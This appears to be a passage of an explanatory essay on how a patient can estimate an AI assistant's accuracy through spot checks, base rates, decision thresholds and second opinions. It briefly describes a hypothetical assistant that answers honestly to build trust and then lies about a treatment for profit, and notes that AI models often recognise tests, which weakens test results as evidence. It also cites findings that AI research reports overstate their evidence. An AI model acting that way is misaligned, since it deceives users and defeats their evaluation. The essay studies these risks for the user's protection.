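Most people's feedback lies somewhere between the full correction in these experiments and none at all. A patient may hear a pharmacist's opinion, which is usually right but not always. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, studied this middle ground with a game about an imaginary planet. In each round, either a blue or a green policy was better, and a news station showed which one each of its five experts endorsed. There were four kinds of station:

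- At the helpful station, each expert was right 75% of the time.
- At the random station, each expert was right half of the time.
- At the opposite station, each expert was right only 25% of the time.
- At the biased station, each expert was right 90% of the time when blue was better but only 50% when green was.

An ideal listener would ignore the random station and reverse the opposite station's recommendations. If three of the biased station's five experts endorse blue, there is an 81% probability that green is the better policy, because more of them would usually have endorsed blue if it were better.

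One group of 123 people found out the right answer after every round. Within 28 rounds, they learned to reverse the opposite station's advice and did almost as well with it as with the helpful station. They still gave the random station a little weight, and many missed the bias.

Another group of 111 people saw an "Independent Council" of five more experts instead of the right answer. The researchers told them that each expert was right 75% of the time, which means the council's majority was right about 90% of the time. People in this group still trusted the helpful station more than the random one, but they kept treating the random station as informative. The opposite station misled them at first, and they mostly ended up ignoring it rather than reversing its advice. On average, they didn't detect the bias.

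An ideal Bayesian learner did nearly as well with the council's endorsements as with full feedback, so the weaker feedback was not the main reason people struggled. The endorsements held much more information than people extracted. Schulz and colleagues also found that people in both groups initially assumed a station would be somewhat helpful, which makes a bad source slower to discover. Every group received some feedback, so the results show that people can learn from a fairly good outside check, but they do not show that people can learn without one.

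Some participants saw that an untrustworthy source can be useful. They gave the opposite station the lowest trust ratings, but agreed more strongly that it improved their decisions than that they trusted it.

### Why the results differ

Without feedback, people learned something about advisers' accuracy in the dot-counting experiments, but their reliance showed no learning in the conversations. This is the clearest conflict in the evidence, and several differences between the two settings help to explain it.

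| Experiment | Participant's own accuracy | What agreement revealed | Did reliance without feedback follow accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pescetelli and Yeung, 1 | About 70% | Accuracy, because errors were independent | Yes |
| Pescetelli and Yeung, 2 | About 70% | Little, because errors were partly shared | Slightly, but agreement mattered more |
| Jones and colleagues, 2 | About 50% | Nothing, by design | No |

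One difference is that people could rely more on their own confidence in the dot task, where those who feel sure are usually right. Jones and colleagues chose questions that fool people, and 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who marked an adviser down for contradicting such answers would penalise a good adviser nearly as often as a bad one.

The choice of questions removed even this small signal. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two that they had answered confidently but incorrectly. The always-right assistant agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the other two, while the always-wrong assistant did the reverse. With either assistant, participants therefore saw two agreements and two disagreements, all on answers they felt sure of. Even a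 perfect Bayesian who looked only at the assistant's answers would have trusted both assistants equally. The participants' failure to learn is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than it first appears, though they could have learned something from the arguments.

The number of encounters differed too. Participants in the first dot experiment heard each adviser about 100 times, while those in the conversations had only four chances to judge the assistant before the last question.

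The form of the advice also affects how easily people notice an adviser's ignorance. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned to prefer better advisers without feedback. An adviser would have revealed their ignorance by dating the US constitution to 1450, or by saying it could be from any time between 1100 and 2020. A choice between two answers reveals much less, and an assistant that can explain its choice fluently may make even a bad answer seem reasonable.

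Conversation can also expose an error, because a false position is sometimes hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9, and when the model had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time. But how much conversation helped depended on how sure participants already were of their own answers. Across all four experiments, true arguments were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when people were 90% sure, but only about one point more persuasive when they were 50% sure. These figures come only from conversations in which the assistant's record could not distort the comparison.

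## How little outside checking is enough?

In those experiments, feedback after every answer helped people recognise bad advisers, but few patients will get that much feedback. The assistant's answers alone can't establish its accuracy, so some information has to come from outside. A small amount can be enough, even if it doesn't include the correct answer to any question.

### Knowing how many are true, but not which

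Suppose a pharmacist writes two lists of 100 statements about medicines. The pharmacist tells the patient that 80 statements on the first list and 20 on the second are true, but doesn't say which ones. The assistant says that 78 statements on the first list and 42 on the second are true.

Let s be the assistant's sensitivity and f its rate of false yeses, which is 1 minus its specificity. If both are the same for the two lists, then

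0.8s + 0.2f = 0.78

0.2s + 0.8f = 0.42

Adding the equations gives s + f = 1.2. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6(s − f) = 0.36, so s − f = 0.6. The sensitivity is therefore 90%, the rate of false yeses is 30% and the specificity is 70%. The equations have no mirror-image solution this time, because the patient knows which list is mostly true.

*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version of this result for programs that sort items into two classes. Two sets of unlabelled items with different, known shares of each class are enough for an unbiased estimate of a program's error rate, but a single set with known shares is not. Predicting the program's accuracy on a third set also requires knowing the share of each class in that set. For example, on questions with a base rate of 30%, this assistant would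 be right 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76% of the time.

With only the first list, the assistant's accuracy on that list could be anywhere from 58% to 98%. A patient who assumed that the assistant was equally accurate on true and false statements could solve 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.78 for its accuracy, a, and get 97%, but the assistant was right on only 86% of the list. If half the statements had been true, this assumption would not have helped, because an assistant of any accuracy would have said yes half the time.

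The two lists should have very different shares of true statements, because the formula divides by the difference between them. With 100 statements on each list, 80 of them true on one and 20 on the other, the typical error in the estimated sensitivity is about five percentage points. With 55 and 45 true statements, it would be about 27 points. The assumed shares must also be accurate. If the lists assumed to have 80 and 20 true statements actually had 70 and 30, the same assistant would appear to have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

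Someone who can write such lists can usually supply the answers too, so the method is more useful when the totals come from another source. For example, a clinic may know from earlier surveys how common an infection is in two groups of patients, but not which patients have it.

### Thirty random checks

Suppose the patient picks 30 of the assistant's answers at random, asks a pharmacist about them, and learns that all 30 are right. If the assistant's error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)³⁰. This chance is about 4% for an error rate of 10%, so the patient can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%.

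*Missing data as data* gives the general shortcut, the "rule of three" of Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If n random checks find no errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 3/n. Lowering the upper limit to 1% therefore takes 300 error-free checks, and lowering it to one in 1,000, which might matter for dangerous drug combinations, takes 3,000. A single error among the 30 answers would raise the limit from 10% to about 15%. The limit hardly depends on how many answers the assistant has given in total, so 30 checks give nearly the same limit for 10,000 answers as for 1,000.

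The rule assumes that a check always detects an error if there is one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the rule to drug trials, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they are reassured by a report of none. If the pharmacist would notice only half of the assistant's errors, 30 clean checks would show only that the error rate is below about 19%, not 10%.

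The checked answers must also be a random sample. Medical researchers call it verification bias when a test's result determines who gets the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above some threshold, so there is little information about how many men below it have cancer. The paper reports that statistical corrections for this bias are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

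The patient would have the same problem if they phoned the pharmacist only when the assistant said yes. In the original set of 100 questions, the assistant said yes 38 times and was right 24 times, so it would appear to be 63% accurate instead of 80%. Because the patient would never check a no, its sensitivity would appear to be 100% and its specificity zero. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern, with sensitivity too high and specificity too low.

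Checking only the answers that look odd is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't show how common they are. Suppose ten of the 100 answers look odd and five of those are wrong, as are 15 of the 90 that look fine. A patient who checks only the odd ones and assumes the rest are right will estimate an error rate of 5%, when the true rate is 20%. A better plan is to check all ten odd answers and a random 30 of the rest. If five of those 30 are wrong, the patient can estimate that about 15 of the 90 are wrong, which brings the total to about 20 errors in 100 answers.

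### Making a few checks go further

A second assistant can easily mark thousands of answers, but it will make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of reliable checks to correct its overall pass rate. Suppose the second assistant passes 90% of 10,000 answers. The pharmacist then marks 100 further answers, chosen at random, and passes 76% of them, while the second assistant passes 88% of the same 100. The second assistant's pass rate on those 100 is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 90% − 12% = 78%.

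According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate remains unbiased even when the marker is biased. The two assistants can therefore share mistakes without biasing the estimate, because the pharmacist's sample shows how much those mistakes inflate the marks. Shared mistakes would ruin an estimate based on the assistants' agreement.

How much the second assistant helps depends on how well it marks the first one's answers. A formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) allows a rough calculation. Suppose the first assistant is 80% accurate and the second passes 95% of its right answers. If the second catches 90% of the wrong answers, 100 checks by the pharmacist estimate the first assistant's accuracy as precisely as about 260 would without the second. If it catches only half of the wrong answers, the 100 checks are equivalent to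 about 116 without it.

A few correctly labelled items can also reveal that an assistant is wrong more often than chance. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated such a model and found that its accuracy could not be determined from unlabelled answers. Once some items had correct labels, the estimates from prediction-powered inference and a second method were almost correct on average. A single estimate from prediction-powered inference was still typically off by about 5 to 11 percentage points, depending on the simulation.

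### Answers that carry their own check

Some answers come with a way to check them. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof, a programmer can run code, and a patient can open a source that the assistant cites. The adviser's reliability then matters much less, because a valid proof is valid even if it comes from an unreliable source. But the user still needs to confirm that the check covers what they asked.

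With proofs, the weak point is the translation from ordinary language into a formal statement. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists ways it can go wrong, such as leaving out an assumption, reversing an implication, or replacing the claim with a different, provable one. For example, someone might ask for a proof that one key opens every door and receive a valid proof that every door has some key that opens it. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested ways to catch such errors on 2,183 paired statements. Checking that the formal statement was well formed caught 41% of the bad translations, and an AI judge caught 63%. Their own method, which tests whether the formal statement has the consequences the original should have, caught 90%.

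Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 fix 500 real software problems. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still failed on some other input. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 AI-written fixes that had passed the original tests but failed stricter ones, and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete.

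Formal verification can cover every permitted input, but only if someone correctly specifies what the code should do. When Ma and colleagues gave a model a correct specification, it solved 95% of the problems, up from 85%. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, usually because they described only part of the required behaviour.

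For most questions, the patient has no proof or program to check, but may have a source. A working link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that at least 94% of the leading models' links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages. Yet the pages supported the stated facts only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failures may have been sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.

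Even a claim that matches its source may be too strong. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written research reports with all the documents each report cited. An AI judge rated at least 22% of the conclusions as materially stronger than the evidence warranted, for each of the seven systems on every set of questions. The share was about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A reader who opens only one supporting source may miss the overstatement, because the evidence against it may be in another cited document.

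### Evidence about the adviser

A patient who can't check an answer may still find evidence about the adviser. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Main difficulty for a novice |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A quick, smooth reply may show debating skill instead of knowledge |
| Agreement from other experts | They may be repeating each other |
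| Ratings and credentials from other experts | These also rest on agreement among experts |
| The experts' interests and biases | A whole field may share a bias |
| Track records | The novice must find out which past answers were right |

According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds evidence exactly when that expert is more likely to share the first one's view if it is true than if it is false. A guru's devoted follower fails this condition, however accurate the guru is.

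An adviser's interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient could ask who pays for an AI assistant and whether the payer gains when it recommends a particular product.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice who can't check an expert's answer today may be able to later. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. The patient could check the assistant in the same way, over a shorter period, by asking it to predict next week's blood test results.

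Published test results are track records that someone else has compiled. They can cover thousands of questions, far more than the patient could check, but the testers choose the questions and the patient has to trust their marking.

These kinds of evidence may still not be enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better justified judgment when experts conflict, and argues for abandoning the problem as Goldman posed it. A patient deciding how far to trust one assistant needs less, because even a rough estimate of its accuracy would help.

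### From questions you can check to questions you can't

All of these methods except the evidence about interests rely, directly or indirectly, on answers that somebody can check. The patient most needs the assistant for questions whose answers nobody can check, and has to assume that its accuracy on the checkable ones carries over.

*Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility* (Hu and Ho, 2024) models how a listener might use what they already know to judge a source. The source rates how healthy broccoli and avocado are, and the listener knows something only about broccoli. From the broccoli rating, the listener infers how knowledgeable the source is, whether it is trying to inform, and whether it is biased. A listener who has had only good experiences with broccoli finds the source more credible if it gives broccoli the top rating, while one with mixed experiences finds it more credible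 if it gives a middling rating.

*Common sense reasoning about credibility* (Hu and Ho, 2024), a shorter account of the model, concludes that a rational listener must base such judgments on "some kernel of shared knowledge". In the model, this kernel is necessary but not sufficient. The listener can apply the broccoli rating to avocado only because the model assumes that the source's knowledge and helpfulness are the same for both foods. The model treats bias as specific to each topic, so a source that is neutral about broccoli may still be promoting avocado.

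A dishonest adviser can exploit the same assumption. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models advisers whose motives are uncertain. Such an adviser gains credibility by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then does best to "cash in" on that reputation. For example, suppose a dishonest assistant could earn its owner $1 by lying about an ordinary question and $500 by recommending an unnecessary treatment, but would lose the patient as a customer after one detected lie. Its best plan might be to answer every ordinary question honestly until it could recommend the treatment. An equally knowledgeable honest assistant would build up the same record, so the record wouldn't help the patient tell which kind they had. Schottmüller (2016), in *Too good to be truthful*, adds that an adviser with a better reputation for competence has more reason to push its own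 agenda.

These models apply to advisers that mislead strategically. An assistant that only makes honest mistakes does not save them for the important questions. Random checks also protect against a strategic adviser if they include high-stakes questions and the adviser can't tell which answers someone will check. AI models often identify a situation as a possible test, so their behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

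Even without deception, accuracy in one subject may not carry over to another, though models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared AI models' scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate professional work or tasks that involve using software tools. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. For each of those four, Zhu also predicted models' scores from their average score on the other eleven benchmarks. These predictions explained an average of about 77% of the variation between models. This pattern arises partly because newer models are better at most things, so it may be a poorer guide when choosing between two assistants released at the same time.

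A model's results on some tests do not always predict its results on others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that models' rankings in most subjects closely matched their general ranking, but the correlation was only 0.44 for college mathematics. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, though this figure may come from only a handful of models.

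Rankings also don't show how often an assistant is right, which the patient needs to know. The best model on two tests might be right 95% of the time on one and 60% on the other. If an assistant is the best available for questions about side effects, that may be a good reason to choose it for questions about rare drug combinations, but it could be wrong much more often on those.

Training may widen the gap between how well an AI assistant answers questions with checkable answers and how well it answers others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained fairly small models and found that rewards from an automatic answer-checker improved their mathematics and coding, but that gains on open-ended tasks soon levelled off. If a company relied heavily on such training, its assistant's record on checkable questions could lead people to overestimate how well it answers the rest.

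The evidence on difficulty is less direct. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training models on easy questions helped less with harder ones, and training on hard questions helped less with easier ones, as the gap in difficulty grew. This result is about training, but it suggests that easy and hard questions draw on partly different abilities. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), leading models of the time could solve competition mathematics but often failed on tasks that people find easy, including famous puzzles altered to make them trivial. Current models may well do better, but a patient still can't assume that an assistant that gets hard questions right will also get easy ones right.

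People can misjudge what a model's answers to some questions imply about how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people who saw what a model got right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. The models' abilities did not follow the pattern people expected, and when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

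A more systematic comparison of questions may work better. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning they require. For 15 models, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than programs trained on the questions' text, especially on new tasks. A patient who can't check an answer could in principle look up how well the assistant does on checkable questions with the same ratings.

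But researchers can test such predictions only on questions with known answers, and whatever makes a question uncheckable may also make it harder for the assistant. For example, if nobody has studied a combination of two drugs, there is no research for the patient to check the answer against or for the assistant to have learned from.

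## What should a person who relies on one assistant do?

The patient eventually has to decide whether to take the ibuprofen, and a rough estimate of the assistant's accuracy may be enough for that. Suppose the assistant says that ibuprofen is safe with the blood-pressure drug. If that is right, taking a tablet brings a benefit B, because the headache goes away. If it is wrong, the tablet does harm, a loss L. Both are measured against doing nothing, which counts as zero. If p is the probability that the advice is right, the average gain from following it is

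pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p(B + L) is greater than L, so the patient should follow the advice if

p > L/(B + L)

If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%.

Here p is the probability that this particular answer is right. It can be well below the assistant's overall accuracy, as in the cough example.

The threshold applies to advice to do something. If the assistant had warned against ibuprofen, the patient would still need to be more than 90% sure the drug was safe before taking it. Heeding a warning therefore takes much less trust than acting on a reassurance.

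### When the accuracy lies in a range

A patient who knows only that the assistant's advice is between 70% and 95% likely to be right knows enough to settle many decisions. The ratios in this table are invented for illustration.

| Advice | Loss compared with benefit | Threshold | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the tablet in the evening to feel less dizzy | Equal | 50% | Follow it |
| Take ibuprofen for a headache | 9 times | 90% | Depends where in the range p lies |
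| Stop the drug because readings are normal | 99 times | 99% | Don't act on this advice alone |

In general, the patient should follow the advice if the loss is less than about 2.3 times the benefit, and refuse it if the loss is more than 19 times the benefit. A better estimate within the range would not change either decision.

Between those limits, a patient who can judge how plausible each value of p is can use the average weighted by plausibility. If 70% and 95% are equally plausible, the average is 82.5%, so the patient should either not take the ibuprofen or check the advice first.

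### What a check is worth

Suppose the ibuprofen's benefit (B) is worth $10 to the patient, its harm (L) would be as bad as losing $90, and the advice is right with probability p. A pharmacist can say for certain whether it is right. If the patient would otherwise have refused the advice, checking with the pharmacist gains them pB on average. If they would have followed it, checking saves them (1 − p)L on average. The check is worth the smaller of these two amounts.

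The check is worth $7 if p is 70%, $9 if p is 90% and $4.50 if p is 95%. So the patient should pay for a check that costs less than $4.50 wherever p lies in the range, and never pay more than $9. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar general result, that the best policy has two thresholds and a costly check is worthwhile only between them. If asking the pharmacist costs $3, the thresholds for p are 30% and about 97%.

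By a classical principle, a check has value only if it can change the decision, so a fallible check may be worth nothing. Suppose the patient is 80% sure of the advice and asks a friend who is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors. The friend's agreement would raise the probability that the advice is right to 97%, and disagreement would lower it to 31%. If the patient must be 99% sure to follow the advice, they should refuse it whatever the friend says, so there is no point in asking. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this principle to study software agents that must decide whether to recheck stored information, such as a delivery address, before acting on it. It shows that as errors become more serious, the best choice can change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check.

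The patient can also pay to learn how accurate the assistant is, instead of checking one answer. If accuracies of 70% and 95% are equally plausible, finding out which is correct is worth $2.50 for a single ibuprofen decision, because half of the time it would change the decision, for an average gain of $5. Checking the answer itself would be worth $8.25. But knowing the assistant's accuracy also helps with other questions of the same kind, so it would be worth $100 over 40 such decisions.

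All these calculations include the option of doing nothing, which people with an assistant may neglect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 3,132 people across five experiments faced difficult questions about films and could always decline to answer. When they had access to AI advice, they almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them decline only modestly more often.

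### Answering first

A patient who writes down an answer before asking the assistant keeps the two judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI also judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

The researchers calculated how this procedure would have performed on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In all ten, it beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides. The average improvement was about 4.5 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

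Most of the improvement came from overcoming distrust. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The benefit depends on who breaks the tie. If the patient's accuracy is h, the assistant's a and the second person's t, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

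ha + h(1 − a)t + (1 − h)at

Suppose a patient answers yes-or-no questions with 60% accuracy, her assistant is 80% accurate, and she asks a third person only when she and the assistant disagree. If everyone's errors are independent and the third person is a friend who is also 60% accurate, she will end up with the right answer 74% of the time, so she would do better to follow the assistant every time. If she asks a 90% accurate pharmacist instead, she will be right 88% of the time, and she has to call the pharmacist about only 44% of the questions.

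With no one to break ties, the patient can still use their own answers to decide when to check the assistant's. A check is most useful when the two disagree, because in this example the assistant is right 73% of the time when they disagree and 86% when they agree. The patient should avoid simply splitting the difference, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own estimates first still moved about halfway to an AI's estimate, whether or not this made them more accurate.

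### Asking someone else

A second opinion can make people more cautious without making them more accurate. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Those who also saw another person's judgment of each review followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy didn't improve. The results were similar when the researchers said the second opinion came from another AI.

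Some of these second opinions were poor. One group of second advisers agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews, so they could have been right on at most 55%. When asking was optional, people who asked followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only if the second adviser usually agreed with the AI.

More recent results are somewhat better. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people received advice from one, three or five prediction programs, each 70% accurate. They made more accurate decisions with three programs than with one in two of three tasks, while five had no clear advantage over one. People often followed unanimous advice even when it was wrong. Those who had correctly predicted someone's income kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three programs contradicted it, compared with 60% when one program gave the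 same answer as they did.

An AI that agrees with a person can also mislead them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied teams of experienced quiz players who answered first and then saw answers from two AIs. The teams rarely missed a correct AI answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

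If two assistants are each 80% accurate and make mistakes independently, their agreement on the ibuprofen decision would raise the probability that the advice is right to 94%, which is above the threshold. If they shared enough mistakes to be wrong together on 12% of questions instead of 4%, the probability would be only 86%. A pharmacist is usually a better second adviser than another assistant because a pharmacist is less likely to share the first assistant's mistakes.

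### Keeping a record

Without feedback, people rarely learn how good an adviser is, so it makes sense to write down the assistant's answers and mark them right or wrong when later events settle them. Suppose the patient again thinks that 70% and 95% accuracy are equally plausible. If ten settled answers all turn out to be right, the patient's average estimate of the assistant's accuracy rises from 82.5% to 94%, enough to justify taking the ibuprofen. If one of the ten is wrong, it rises only to 88%. This assumes that the assistant is as accurate about ibuprofen as about the questions that happened to get settled.

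The quiz teams provide some evidence that experience of this kind helps. They saw how well the AIs did during the tournament, and when two AIs disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The topics changed between rounds and there was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. The teams could also silence an AI that kept answering wrongly, but Gor and colleagues found that they made 73% of these decisions later than they should have.

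### Asking for something to check

Assistants often mention authorities without giving a source the user can open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed records of real conversations with several assistants. Almost 32% of the relevant answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers in their next message. The records don't show whether users also checked elsewhere.

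The patient could ask for the exact sentence in the drug's leaflet, instead of asking "Are you sure?", and then read it in the leaflet itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research finding that explanations stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Gor and colleagues found that explanations pointing to specific clues in a question helped teams abandon wrong answers. But players were also drawn to explanations containing quotations, which were a poorer sign of accuracy than sound reasoning.

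### When the assistant relies on other sources

An assistant that searches the web has the patient's problem too, because it must judge sources whose claims it often can't check. Its sources can be wrong, and it can also misreport them. If the sources are right 90% of the time and the assistant reports them correctly 95% of the time, only about 86% of its answers will be both faithful and true. That is too low for the ibuprofen decision, even though both figures are at least 90%.

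In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how six models weigh conflicting sources. In one scenario, four sources discussed how many customers a company keeps, and one supported an unusual estimate with a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for its survey size. The models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they examined this claim alone, but they often gave it considerable weight when they had to combine all four sources. Across three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. One model called the margin suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source "significant weight".

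Some of the errors arose because the models did not recognise the flaw, which they rarely spotted in the marketing scenario even when they examined it alone. Instructions to check the statistics seem to have helped some models tell good evidence from bad, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that they made models sceptical of both. On a scale from 0 (siding with the other sources) to 1 (adopting the unusual estimate), a checklist of the exact flaws cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Few users could write such a checklist, because they would have to know what was wrong. Asking about each source in a separate conversation would be easier, although the models then criticised valid claims too.

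Models also make little use of a source's reputation. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, told 13 models, up to GPT-5, that a named news site had given a particular answer to a numerical question. The amount by which the models changed their answers correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Asking the models to rate the site's reliability beforehand raised the correlation with reliability to only about 0.09. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that open-weight models preferred government sources and newspapers to individuals, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

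A single bad document can mislead a system that searches widely. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), researchers gave AI research agents one document arguing for a false conclusion, and the share of reports endorsing that conclusion rose from zero to 54.7% on average. *DeepStress* (2026) found that several open-weight search agents barely reacted to documents that looked clearly untrustworthy, while GPT-based ones more often declined to answer or kept searching. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no benchmark checks every step from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source, so a patient can't yet look up how well an assistant handles the whole process.

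### The cost of too much distrust

Ignoring a good assistant can also be a mistake, and it was the more common one in Berger and colleagues' data. Its cost depends on the decision. In the ibuprofen example, refusing advice that is 95% likely to be right gives up an average of $5, while following advice that is 70% likely to be right loses an average of $20. This fits the argument in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) that too much reliance is the more serious error in health care.

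*The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that relying too little on advice can be as harmful as relying too much. If following correct advice gains a person $10 and following wrong advice loses them $10, then following advice that is 70% likely to be right gains $4 on average, and refusing advice that is 95% likely to be right gives up $9 on average. Anywhere in that range, the person does better on average by following the advice.

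In an emergency, even a poor assistant's advice may be worth following. Suppose it tells a patient with chest pain to go to hospital, and staying at home when the advice is right would be 100 times as bad as a needless trip. The patient should then go if the advice has more than a 1/101 chance of being right, or about 1%, even if the assistant is usually wrong about chest pain.
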